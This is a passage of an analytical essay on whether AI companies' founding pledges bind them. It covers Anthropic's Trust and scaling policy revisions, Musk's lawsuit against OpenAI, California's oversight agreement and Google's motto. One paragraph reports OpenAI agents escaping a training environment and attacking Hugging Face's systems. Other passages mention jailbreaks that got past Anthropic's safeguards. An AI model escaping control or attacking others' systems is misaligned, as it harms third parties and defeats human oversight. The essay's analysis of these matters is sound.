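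But Anthropic kept the details to itself for years. loops examined the certificate in early October 2026 and found no way to override the Trust. Turning the Trust's share into ordinary stock would have required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stockholders. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret, as was a separate voting agreement. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. A recruit who joined Anthropic because of the Trust could not have known how many stockholders it would take to undo it.

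Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and filed the public version on 26 October. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, the employees are a more important check than they may realise, because the founders would need their help. Anthropic planned to give staff Class E stock, which has no financial value and votes only on "certain limited matters". Outside investors have much less say, and Anthropic warned that buyers of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which stockholders vote.

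Unlike the Trust's power, the founders' power can end, because their special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the company that holds it for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the prospectus, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The whole structure binds the founders' successors more tightly than it binds the founders. That suits people who trust themselves with powerful AI and worry about their successors, but a promise to humanity ought to bind the founders too.

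### The late majority on Anthropic's board

In May 2024 TIME, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, reported that the Trust would choose three of five directors by that November. A year later Anthropic's website still listed four directors, and the Trust had not appointed a majority of them.

The Trust's appointees seem to have gained a majority, four of the seven seats, in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors from the Trust and three elected by stockholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. If loops is right about who appointed whom, the Trust's directors were a majority for about five weeks in the 23 months after November 2024.

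The trustees may be more to blame for this than Anthropic, since filling the seats was their job. There is also no sign that the board split over anything important while the seat was empty. Still, anyone who relied on the 2023 announcement would have expected the Trust to control the board much sooner, and for longer than five weeks.

The prospectus complicates the Trust's power to elect directors. As Ortutay reported, the Trust needs the consent of a board committee to seat its fourth director. Nasdaq normally requires independent nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and governance committee. If this is the committee whose consent the Trust needs, Amodei, a founder, has a say in the Trust's choice of that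 director because the Trust's control of the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption.

### Whether a donor can enforce a founding pledge

Public officials could enforce OpenAI's certificate from the start. Musk's lawsuit raised the question of whether a donor could also enforce the nonprofit's purpose.

OpenAI asked the court to reject Elon Musk's claims without a trial, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 15 January 2026. At that stage a judge decides only whether there is a real dispute about the facts, not who is right.

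OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing, or legal right to sue. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, relying partly on two California cases. In 1964 the state's Supreme Court allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity to sue, because the attorney general can't police every charity alone. In 2005 another California court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and lung surgery, after the University of California, Los Angeles, took the money and failed to hire a qualified surgeon. She also relied on a newer edition of the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of trust law, which lists the person who creates a charitable trust among those who may enforce it.

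OpenAI also pointed out that most of Musk's money had reached it through donor-advised funds, which legally own whatever people put in them. The judge thought this made no difference, because Musk had recommended the gifts and the funds had made them. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would have left many other charitable gifts without a donor who could enforce their terms.

The harder issue was whether Musk had created a trust. A charitable trust is property given for a stated charitable purpose, and those who hold the property must use it for that purpose. A gift to a hospital for medical research can create one, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. Musk testified that he gave his money on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said he had simply given money to a charity. Microsoft noted that OpenAI did not disclose any agreement with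 him when it applied for its tax exemption in 2016. Gonzalez Rogers left the question for trial.

Her reasoning would probably not have helped Open Philanthropy, which gave its $30 million for general support and so would have struggled to show that it had created a trust. Musk was in a better position because he could point to private conversations about what his money was for, but no agreed written terms settled what he and the others had meant. A donor who wanted to bind OpenAI could have put one sentence about nonprofit status in a grant letter, but Musk apparently never did.

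The judge also let Musk's claim for promissory fraud go ahead. She thought a jury could find that Altman and Brockman had reassured him about the nonprofit in late 2017 and early 2018 while planning something else. But he had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect "he was being swindled", which made the claim harder to prove. He had to show that he had believed the reassurances anyway. And because he sued in August 2024 and the time limit was three years, he had to show that he had no good reason to discover the fraud before August 2021.

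### The verdict of May 2026

Four claims against OpenAI and its leaders survived the January ruling: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (a breach of a duty of loyalty that misleads someone) and unjust enrichment. Of these, the jury decided only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims. It also decided a claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach of trust.

The nine jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard three weeks of testimony and reached a verdict in less than two hours. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued in time, because they found that he had not. The judge was hearing an expert who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk told her of the verdict. It was advisory,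 but she adopted it immediately.

The jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. They didn't decide whether he had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, overstated the decision when he called it "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts".

The verdict shows that a donor may struggle to enforce a pledge if the lab abandons it openly, one step at a time. He may not have enough grounds to sue after the early steps, and it may be too late to sue by the time the change is obvious. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he couldn't see the full extent of it until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had announced its for-profit company in 2019, and that Altman had sent Musk the terms the year before.

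Musk's lawyer, Molo, said he planned to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult because the time limit was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had to return to what it was in 2015.

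### What the attorneys general demanded

An attorney general can sue over a charitable trust without proving that he attached conditions to a gift, and in California he has ten years to do so. OpenAI operates in California and was incorporated in Delaware, so both states had authority over it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over OpenAI's nonprofit when OpenAI wanted to restructure. Its earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants, with little control over the business. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. This is the clearest case of an outside enforcer changing what a lab did about a founding pledge. It is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without the attorneys general, but it had defended its earlier plan for months.

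In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the new structure if OpenAI met his conditions. Under their agreement, the nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the company. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. OpenAI also had a year to add a nonprofit director who would not sit on the company's board.

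The committee's power to halt a release is far more specific than anything in the certificate or the Charter. Ordinarily, Stokel-Walker notes, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. Ten years earlier, Altman had suggested a bylaw requiring the board to approve dangerous releases. The committee's power is similar, but a release can go ahead unless the committee stops it.

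### The first year of the California agreement

OpenAI has carried out the parts that are easy to check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sits only on the nonprofit's board.

The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Two directors from banking and finance joined both boards in July 2026. The critics also cite a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, had personal stakes in Cerebras.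 The contract may have been good for OpenAI, but a nonprofit board with more independent members would have been better placed to judge whether it was.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than the earlier proposals, but she worried that directors who serve on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said it was very hard to tell how well OpenAI was governed, because it has to publish so little. For example, if the safety committee never halts a release, outsiders may not be able to tell whether OpenAI's models were safe enough, the company fixed problems when the committee raised them privately, or a few part-time directors missed something.

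At least one serious failure has occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta's office says it is investigating. The investigation is a reason to take the agreement seriously, because Bonta can ask for records that neither Musk nor the public could easily get. But it began after the harm was done, and the committee's power is meant to prevent such harm.

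### Enforcers from the start, and enforcers who came later

Pledges about property and control had enforcers from the beginning, largely because the law provides them. From 2015, attorneys general could defend OpenAI's charitable assets, and from 2021, large stockholders could sue over Anthropic's public purpose. From 2023, only Anthropic and its investors could enforce the Trust.

Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce its promise to put safety first until the company's agreement with California. Anthropic's stockholders gained a second power when the company listed its shares. They can now sue if its prospectus misled them about how the Trust works, although a company can avoid that kind of lawsuit by disclosing how weak a promise is. Nobody outside OpenAI has ever had a practical way to make it share its research or help a rival.

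The later enforcement is poor evidence of what the founders originally wanted. OpenAI accepted California's conditions because it wanted something Bonta could block. Anthropic's founders have a stronger claim to having chosen their constraints, since no law required them to create a Trust or to make it harder to change as the company grew. But they also kept a majority of the ordinary votes, and they can still change the Trust if enough of their employees support them.

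## Anthropic's commitment to pause, and its revision in 2026

Nobody outside Anthropic could have made it pause under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so the pledge was only as strong as the company's own understanding of it. People who wrote, defended and rewrote the policy have given conflicting public accounts of what they took it to mean.

### From "we commit to pause" to "would strongly consider pausing"

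The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). More capable models needed tighter security and stronger protection against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the relevant level's requirements.

Anthropic could amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also wrote in 2023 that it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. That exception would hardly have covered a commercial rival with weak safeguards.

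Version 2 of the policy, first issued in October 2024, said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how risky AI systems had become, including its own, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate them. Even so, in May 2025 Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

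Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, lists the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do. A second list sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic wrote of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The lists differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. For such AI, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic's own list includes promises of ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of its development work and published risk assessments.

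Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances. The table compares what it said it would do if its safeguards fell short.

| Situation | 2023 | 2024–25 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
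| No rival is close | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead is clear |
| Rivals are close and their safeguards are weak | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, unless a rival is at the threshold and poses a serious risk | No duty to delay |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |

The middle row matters most because it describes the situation Anthropic expects. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had reached the threshold or was about to. Now it may cross the threshold first, unless it has clear evidence that nobody else will get there soon.

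Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. In early April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments and to approve the reviewers. By July Anthropic said that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy didn't cover. This wording is more favorable to pausing, but any company is free to pause without a policy.

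### Karnofsky's defence of the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. In 2023, he was working with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the general idea of such policies and pitch it to labs. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined full-time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial interest in the company, as one of his critics pointed out.

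Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described three original goals: to push labs to build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. None of these needed an ironclad promise. He thought the embarrassment of missing a published standard would be enough to make a lab work hard to meet it. A substantial voluntary pause without regulation behind it, he wrote, "was never a major part of the hope".

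The record from the time supports Karnofsky. In its first post on the idea, METR suggested that a lab might continue in some scenarios if reckless rivals were pressing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. One critic quoted an essay in which Karnofsky described commitments to delay AI "if needed", but he also recommended an escape clause in that essay. Oliver Habryka, who is otherwise scathing about Anthropic's conduct, agrees that Karnofsky has been consistent. But this evidence only shows what Karnofsky and METR had in mind. Anthropic's leaders wrote their own policy, and at first they gave themselves much less room to continue than METR had suggested.

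Karnofsky also admitted that in 2023 he already thought no lab could protect its models from the most capable states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He expected companies to object to requirements they couldn't meet. If they didn't, and no regulation came, he thought it was still worth agreeing on the aim, and that people would eventually "figure something out". This resembles the earlier example of Ana, who sincerely promised never to patent but had only a 20% chance of holding out. Karnofsky didn't make Anthropic's promise, but if the company's leaders shared his doubts, readers of the 2023 policy would have wanted to know.

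By 2025 Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. He found that work on the protections lost its urgency, because staff could either try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline wouldn't come. He compared this to a five-kilometre race, which a runner will finish faster if she tries to beat her own best time than if she tries for the world record.

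He also worried about how the company judged its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, the policy would require a pause that "could be extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the threshold, or that safeguards were on track, although he doesn't believe anyone made an unreasonable judgment.

The judgements were getting harder. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its latest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That threshold was lower than the ones Karnofsky was most worried about.

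His point about distorted judgement is a good one, but it also implies that the pledge had some force, since nobody feels pressure to avoid triggering a rule they expect to ignore. The usual remedy for such a conflict of interest is outside review. Version 3.0 requires this only for extremely capable models, and only when Anthropic has heavily redacted the public risk report. Karnofsky explained that suitably independent reviewers were hard to find and that Anthropic wanted to gain experience before committing to more, but he conceded that the threshold should ideally be lower.

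He also argued that a lone pause would usually do little good, because there may be a long period in which a lab can't show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help people make certain weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought that stopping in such circumstances would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire. He accepts that a lone pause could be right one day, and has a private document on when that might be.

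Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about fixing design flaws. He thought that today's models did not pose a high risk of catastrophe and that the poor prospects for regulation were not new. But he also argued against waiting until the last possible moment, because that moment might come fairly soon. Anthropic therefore withdrew the pledge as its conditions were getting closer to being met. This gave people who relied on the pledge some warning, but they may already have passed up other ways to protect themselves.

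Anthropic could have kept the old policy and invoked the clause about rivals when it needed to. Karnofsky expected that this would alarm nobody and teach other labs that they could scrap commitments that became inconvenient. Some outsiders drew that lesson from version 3.0 anyway. Rewriting the policy also spared Anthropic from having to announce that AI had become seriously dangerous, though Karnofsky would reply that such an announcement would have been false in February 2026.

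### What staff told people outside the company

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. He says they also told him he should absolutely hold Anthropic to its thresholds, and some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had warned that such protection was unachievable, so Anthropic would eventually have to wreck its business or change the policy. He says the staff dismissed this and suggested he defer to the company's security experts. Karnofsky now largely agrees with Habryka about how difficult such protection is.

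These are one man's recollections, and the employees were answering a critic, so they had a reason to make the policy sound firm. The conversations are better evidence of what staff told outsiders than of what they privately believed.

In 2023 someone complained online that Anthropic had not made clear when it "would actually pause", for how long, or what would let it continue. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who now leads its alignment science work, replied that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. He wrote that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear.

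When Habryka brought this up after the 2026 revision, Hubinger said he had only been pointing out that the text stated the conditions, which the critic had denied. He hadn't been discussing whether Anthropic might change the text. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing her messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

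Hubinger's explanation fits most of the critic's sentence, which asked for details that a policy could supply. It fits less well with the word "actually", which suggests that the critic wanted to know what Anthropic would do. Still, Hubinger seems to have sincerely expected the policy to constrain Anthropic, and to have overestimated how much it would. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause, and he and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By early 2026 the market's estimate was near zero. Hubinger had also argued from the start that such policies would work only if they led to regulation, and he now says people should put less faith in that plan.

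The best corroboration comes from another employee, Drake Thomas, who thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's comment out of context but accepted the broader complaint. In his view, much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement and said he had shown it too, though an employee had little to gain from saying so.

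Karnofsky was more doubtful, as he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and couldn't recall coming across such assurances himself. But he accepted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committed to pausing on its own, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

Mowshowitz made the more serious charge that Anthropic benefited enormously when senior employees believed the policy was binding and told others so, and that outsiders couldn't reasonably regard this as an accident. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, thought Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments might have considered stricter laws.

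Thomas agreed that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment. He disputed the point about laws because he took the aim to be showing that such commitments worked, so that governments would adopt them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, gives this some support, noting that policies of this kind became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. According to Karnofsky, none of the resulting laws came close to requiring a pause.

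In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. As sceptics would expect, he clearly knows that a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic hire. He also has a public-spirited reason to advertise that reputation, if rivals do follow. But a promise about the future can attract recruits and influence rivals as well as an existing practice can, because rivals will notice the recruits long before anyone finds out whether the lab keeps its promise.

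People outside Anthropic may have relied on the policy. Habryka recalls telling people who wanted America to beat China in AI that China would steal the models. They answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. A commenter who had spent a lot of time in discussions about securing AI models replied that nobody there had cited the policy. Habryka explained that he meant people outside computer security, who had less reason to know better.

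### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some of the anger in 2026 came from an older dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, meaning it would not build AI more capable than the best systems elsewhere. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier" when explaining why they worked for a company in the AI race. Mowshowitz had the same impression. He says Anthropic should have known that people were making major life decisions because of it, and that he saw no sign of anyone correcting them. Another critic wrote that early investors had heard the promise from Amodei himself, but cited no source.

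Anthropic's published statements were weaker. In a March 2023 essay on its approach to safety, it said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had also held back the first version of its chatbot, Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic did not say it would always stay behind its rivals, though a reader could reasonably have expected more restraint of this kind.

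By early 2026 Mowshowitz considered Claude to be very clearly at the frontier. Amodei now acknowledges a "real tension" in the company's strategy. He thinks leading the industry lets Anthropic do more to improve other labs' practices but also speeds the industry up.

When Habryka raised the supposed promise with Anthropic employees, many disputed that the company had broken it. He concedes that the evidence is largely private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the employees who spoke to Bloom were describing company policy, repeating something its leaders had said, or expressing their own hopes. Robert Long, who asked about the parallel with the RSP, suggested that Anthropic's official position never strictly implied the promise, but that the company gave a strong impression of it and benefited from doing so. Thomas thought that talk of not pushing the frontier, an assurance Anthropic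 never put in writing, had mattered significantly more for recruitment than the RSP did.

### What the policy got Anthropic to do

Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy, but the policy did affect its work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which were meant to stop novices from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and to protect the models from theft. They included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. He believes Anthropic would not have resisted jailbreaks as well without something very much like the RSP.

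Reaching that standard took cooperation from people who had other priorities. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply and reliably. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed it had met the standard. When someone later proposed relaxing a safeguard, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of embarrassment in 2023. His account is easier to believe because he gave it while arguing against the old policy, and he doubted that the work on jailbreaks had been worth all the effort.

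Habryka guessed that anyone could get past the safeguards with about ten hours of work, but his example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that demonstration said they later found a way past the biological safeguards too. It took about 40 hours, and the flaw was fixed after they reported it.

Anthropic was less strict with itself about security. The month it activated the safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and described this as a minor revision. Karnofsky says some people had believed the company was aiming to stop even its own technical staff from stealing a model, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time it had.

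Anthropic had loosened a rule before. In 2024, a new version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because Anthropic thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. But Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance that year and disclosed several lapses, including a set of tests finished three days late. A company that saw the policy only as publicity would probably not have reported this.

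Under version 3.0, Anthropic sets itself public goals, which it may change, and it has met at least one of them early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. This fits Karnofsky's view that people work harder towards targets they can reach, although Anthropic chose the target and judged the result.

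Anthropic has also slowed down without a pledge requiring it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the decision proactive and said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse.

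The delay shows that a lab can hold back a model without having promised to. But Karnofsky had objected to pauses that might last for years, and six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice. Investors don't seem to have seen it as a sacrifice, since Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

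### One text with several meanings

Karnofsky saw "we commit to pause" as a way to make labs work harder and as a draft for future laws. The employees who spoke to Habryka described it as a constraint that Anthropic could not easily escape. Hubinger says he was pointing out where the lines were. Thomas wrote that no version made clear exactly what a commitment was, and that Anthropic had no secret internal version that did. Anthropic therefore had no single intended meaning for the phrase.

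The strong version of the sceptical view requires that someone knew in 2023 that Anthropic would not pause. Nobody has produced evidence of this, but the founders' private messages about the policy haven't become public, as messages between OpenAI's founders did, so the lack of evidence proves little. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME in 2026 that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were advancing quickly, and denied that the company was making a U-turn. He may have thought the same in 2023 or changed his mind as competition intensified.

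The weak version, in which the founders never considered what keeping the pledge would require, fits the evidence only a little better. Anthropic had specified thresholds and safeguards, and had decided who could approve changes. But in 2023 it did not settle what it would do if ordinary competitors refused to stop, a problem METR was raising at the time. Anthropic did later take up the question, and Karnofsky, who began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, succeeded a year later after what he called a "very long and effortful process". The old commitment was hard to remove, even though nobody outside the company could enforce it.

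The case best supports the view that a pledge binds through the expectations it creates. Anthropic wrote "we commit", its employees repeated the assurance in person, and the man who led the revision accepts that the company was responsible for the impression people got. Staff who joined in late 2023 had the strongest grounds for relying on the pledge, since those who joined after October 2024 could have read the clause about rivals.

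People who joined in the year before the revision have a different complaint. Thomas recalls that staff could read early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025. By May, when Anthropic again published the words "a public commitment", Karnofsky had been arguing for three months that it should give up the promise to pause on its own. The change was still a proposal, and Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved it only shortly before the announcement. A company can't announce every idea its staff debate, but a researcher who asked at an interview in late 2025 whether Anthropic would really pause should have been told that the person leading work on the policy was trying to remove that commitment.

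## Google's "Don't be evil" as a precedent

Anthropic's employees came to disagree about what "we commit to pause" had meant. Google's employees have argued for much longer about "Don't be evil", a motto that sounds more demanding than Anthropic's policy but is far less specific. Its history is a good test of whether a slogan can bind a company.

### A motto that began with engineers

Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail, suggested the motto at a meeting on company values in 2000, according to Livingston's *Paul Buchheit* (2007), a chapter in a book of interviews with founders. Another engineer, Amit Patel, was already writing it on whiteboards in 1999, according to *“Don’t be evil” (Google motto)*, an entry on Barry Popik's website about the origins of phrases.

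Buchheit later said he had wanted a value that would be hard to take out once it was in. He also called the phrase a bit of a jab at competitors who, in his opinion, were exploiting their users. So he wanted it to constrain Google and to make the company look better than its rivals. It probably didn't begin as a way to impress recruits or the public, because its first audience was his colleagues, who were well placed to notice hypocrisy.

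"Don't be evil" soon became famous. Connecticut Public's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* (2021) quotes the author Randall Stross, who described it as the one Google value the public knew well. Stross added that Google's formal version was "You can make money without doing evil." That is a claim that profit and decency are compatible, and it gives no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

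### The founders' letter and the founders' votes

When Google went public in 2004, co-founder Larry Page told investors in the *Founders' IPO Letter* that the company would do better in the long term by doing good things for the world, "even if we forgo some short term gains". He was warning them about some lost profit but expected them to get it back.

Page then made a much more specific claim, that Google did not accept payment for its search results or for including a site in them, and that it labelled its advertising clearly. In *Now That The Other Shoe Has Dropped* (2004), a blog post on the letter, the journalist John Battelle read this passage as explaining what Google meant by evil, and as a swipe at Yahoo.

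Outsiders could check that narrower statement, and it has held up fairly well. Google still doesn't sell places in its ordinary search results. In 2012, however, it gave up the part about payment for inclusion in its product search, where it began charging merchants for listings that had been free. It still followed the part about labels, marking those listings as sponsored. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle had pointed out in 2009 that the law required companies to separate advertisements from search results, so by then Google deserved little credit for doing it.

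The letter also explained who would control the company. New investors would get one vote per share, while many existing shareholders kept shares with ten votes each. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would have 37.6% of the votes, and all the executives and directors together would have 61.4%. Page argued that Google had "a responsibility to the world" and that this structure would help the company meet it, but Jeff Stacey, who ran a service that tracked share offerings, told the Mail & Guardian that it was "all about control."

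The founders' share of the votes has grown since then. When an insider sells a ten-vote share, it normally becomes a one-vote share, so insiders who don't sell end up with a larger share of the votes. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, Page wrote that the aim had been to keep control with the management team, in particular the three of them. By the 2026 annual meeting, he and Brin together held 52.7% of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed.

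This structure protected the motto from investors who might have wanted Google to ignore it. But it also removed people who could have stopped Page and Brin from abandoning the motto, so for them it was the opposite of a commitment device.

Google also lacked the excuse of outside financial pressure. OpenAI's defenders can point to its need for outside funding, and in the theory of amoral drift, the pressure comes from shareholders and others with a stake in profits. Google was profitable, and outside shareholders could not outvote its insiders. If Google gave up a principle, its founders either wanted to or let managers do it.

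### What insiders thought it meant

Schmidt, who joined in 2001, joked to Wired in 2003 that evil was whatever Sergey said was evil. In a radio interview ten years later, he said he had at first thought "Don't be evil" was "the stupidest rule ever", since no book defines evil except perhaps the Bible. He changed his mind at a meeting about a planned advertising product, when an engineer objected that it was evil. The discussion stopped, and Google eventually dropped the product.

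Schmidt told the story on a comedy quiz show, and it flatters Google, so it is only modest evidence. But he described a plausible way for a vague motto to work. The engineer could object without defining evil, and his bosses couldn't easily dismiss the objection because they had endorsed the motto themselves. At a company without such a motto, the same objection might have had no effect.

Google's early code of conduct supports this reading. Google called "Don't be evil" its "informal corporate motto" and described the code as "an intentionally expansive statement of principles". It encouraged staff to take a stand when users' interests were at risk. It also wrote that ethical conduct was as much a practical matter as an ethical one, because its reputation was its most important asset.

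Google is even franker in its current code, where it writes that its high standards help it "hire great people, build great products, and attract loyal users". Sceptics say that AI labs made their pledges for the same reasons. Google tells its recruits about these benefits in a document they have to follow, which would be odd if the standards were a trick to attract them. Its candour fits a company that thinks decency is good for business. It is harder to predict what such a company would do if decency stopped being good for business.

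### China: two decisions under one motto

In January 2006 Google launched a Chinese search service that left out results the government had banned. Schmidt defended the decision, saying Google had worked out an "evil scale" and concluded that refusing to serve Chinese users at all would be worse. Google's *2005 Founders' Letter*, its next annual letter to shareholders, called the motto "our moral compass" for making hard choices. By June 2006 Brin had conceded that Google had compromised its principles in China.

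Four years later the company reversed the decision. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems, partly to get into the email accounts of human rights activists, and that it was no longer willing to censor its results. That March it closed the censored service and sent users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

By leaving China, Google gave up the market with the most internet users, but the sacrifice was limited because Google was well behind its local rival Baidu and earned only a small part of its revenue there. The attack also gave it a reason to leave that had nothing to do with ethics. Leaving was still decent evidence that some of Google's leaders cared about censorship, because a company that cared only about growth would probably have stayed and improved its security.

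The episode is much weaker evidence that the motto bound them. Google's leaders could defend both entering China and leaving it as the less evil choice, and neither defence was absurd, since even a censored search engine gives people some information. A promise never to censor results for a government would have ruled out the 2006 decision, but the motto left that choice to the people in charge, and the result changed when they changed their minds. Even then the matter wasn't settled. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on another censored search service for China. Staff protested, and in 2019 the company told the US Senate that it had ended the project.

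### Project Maven, and the motto that Google didn't delete

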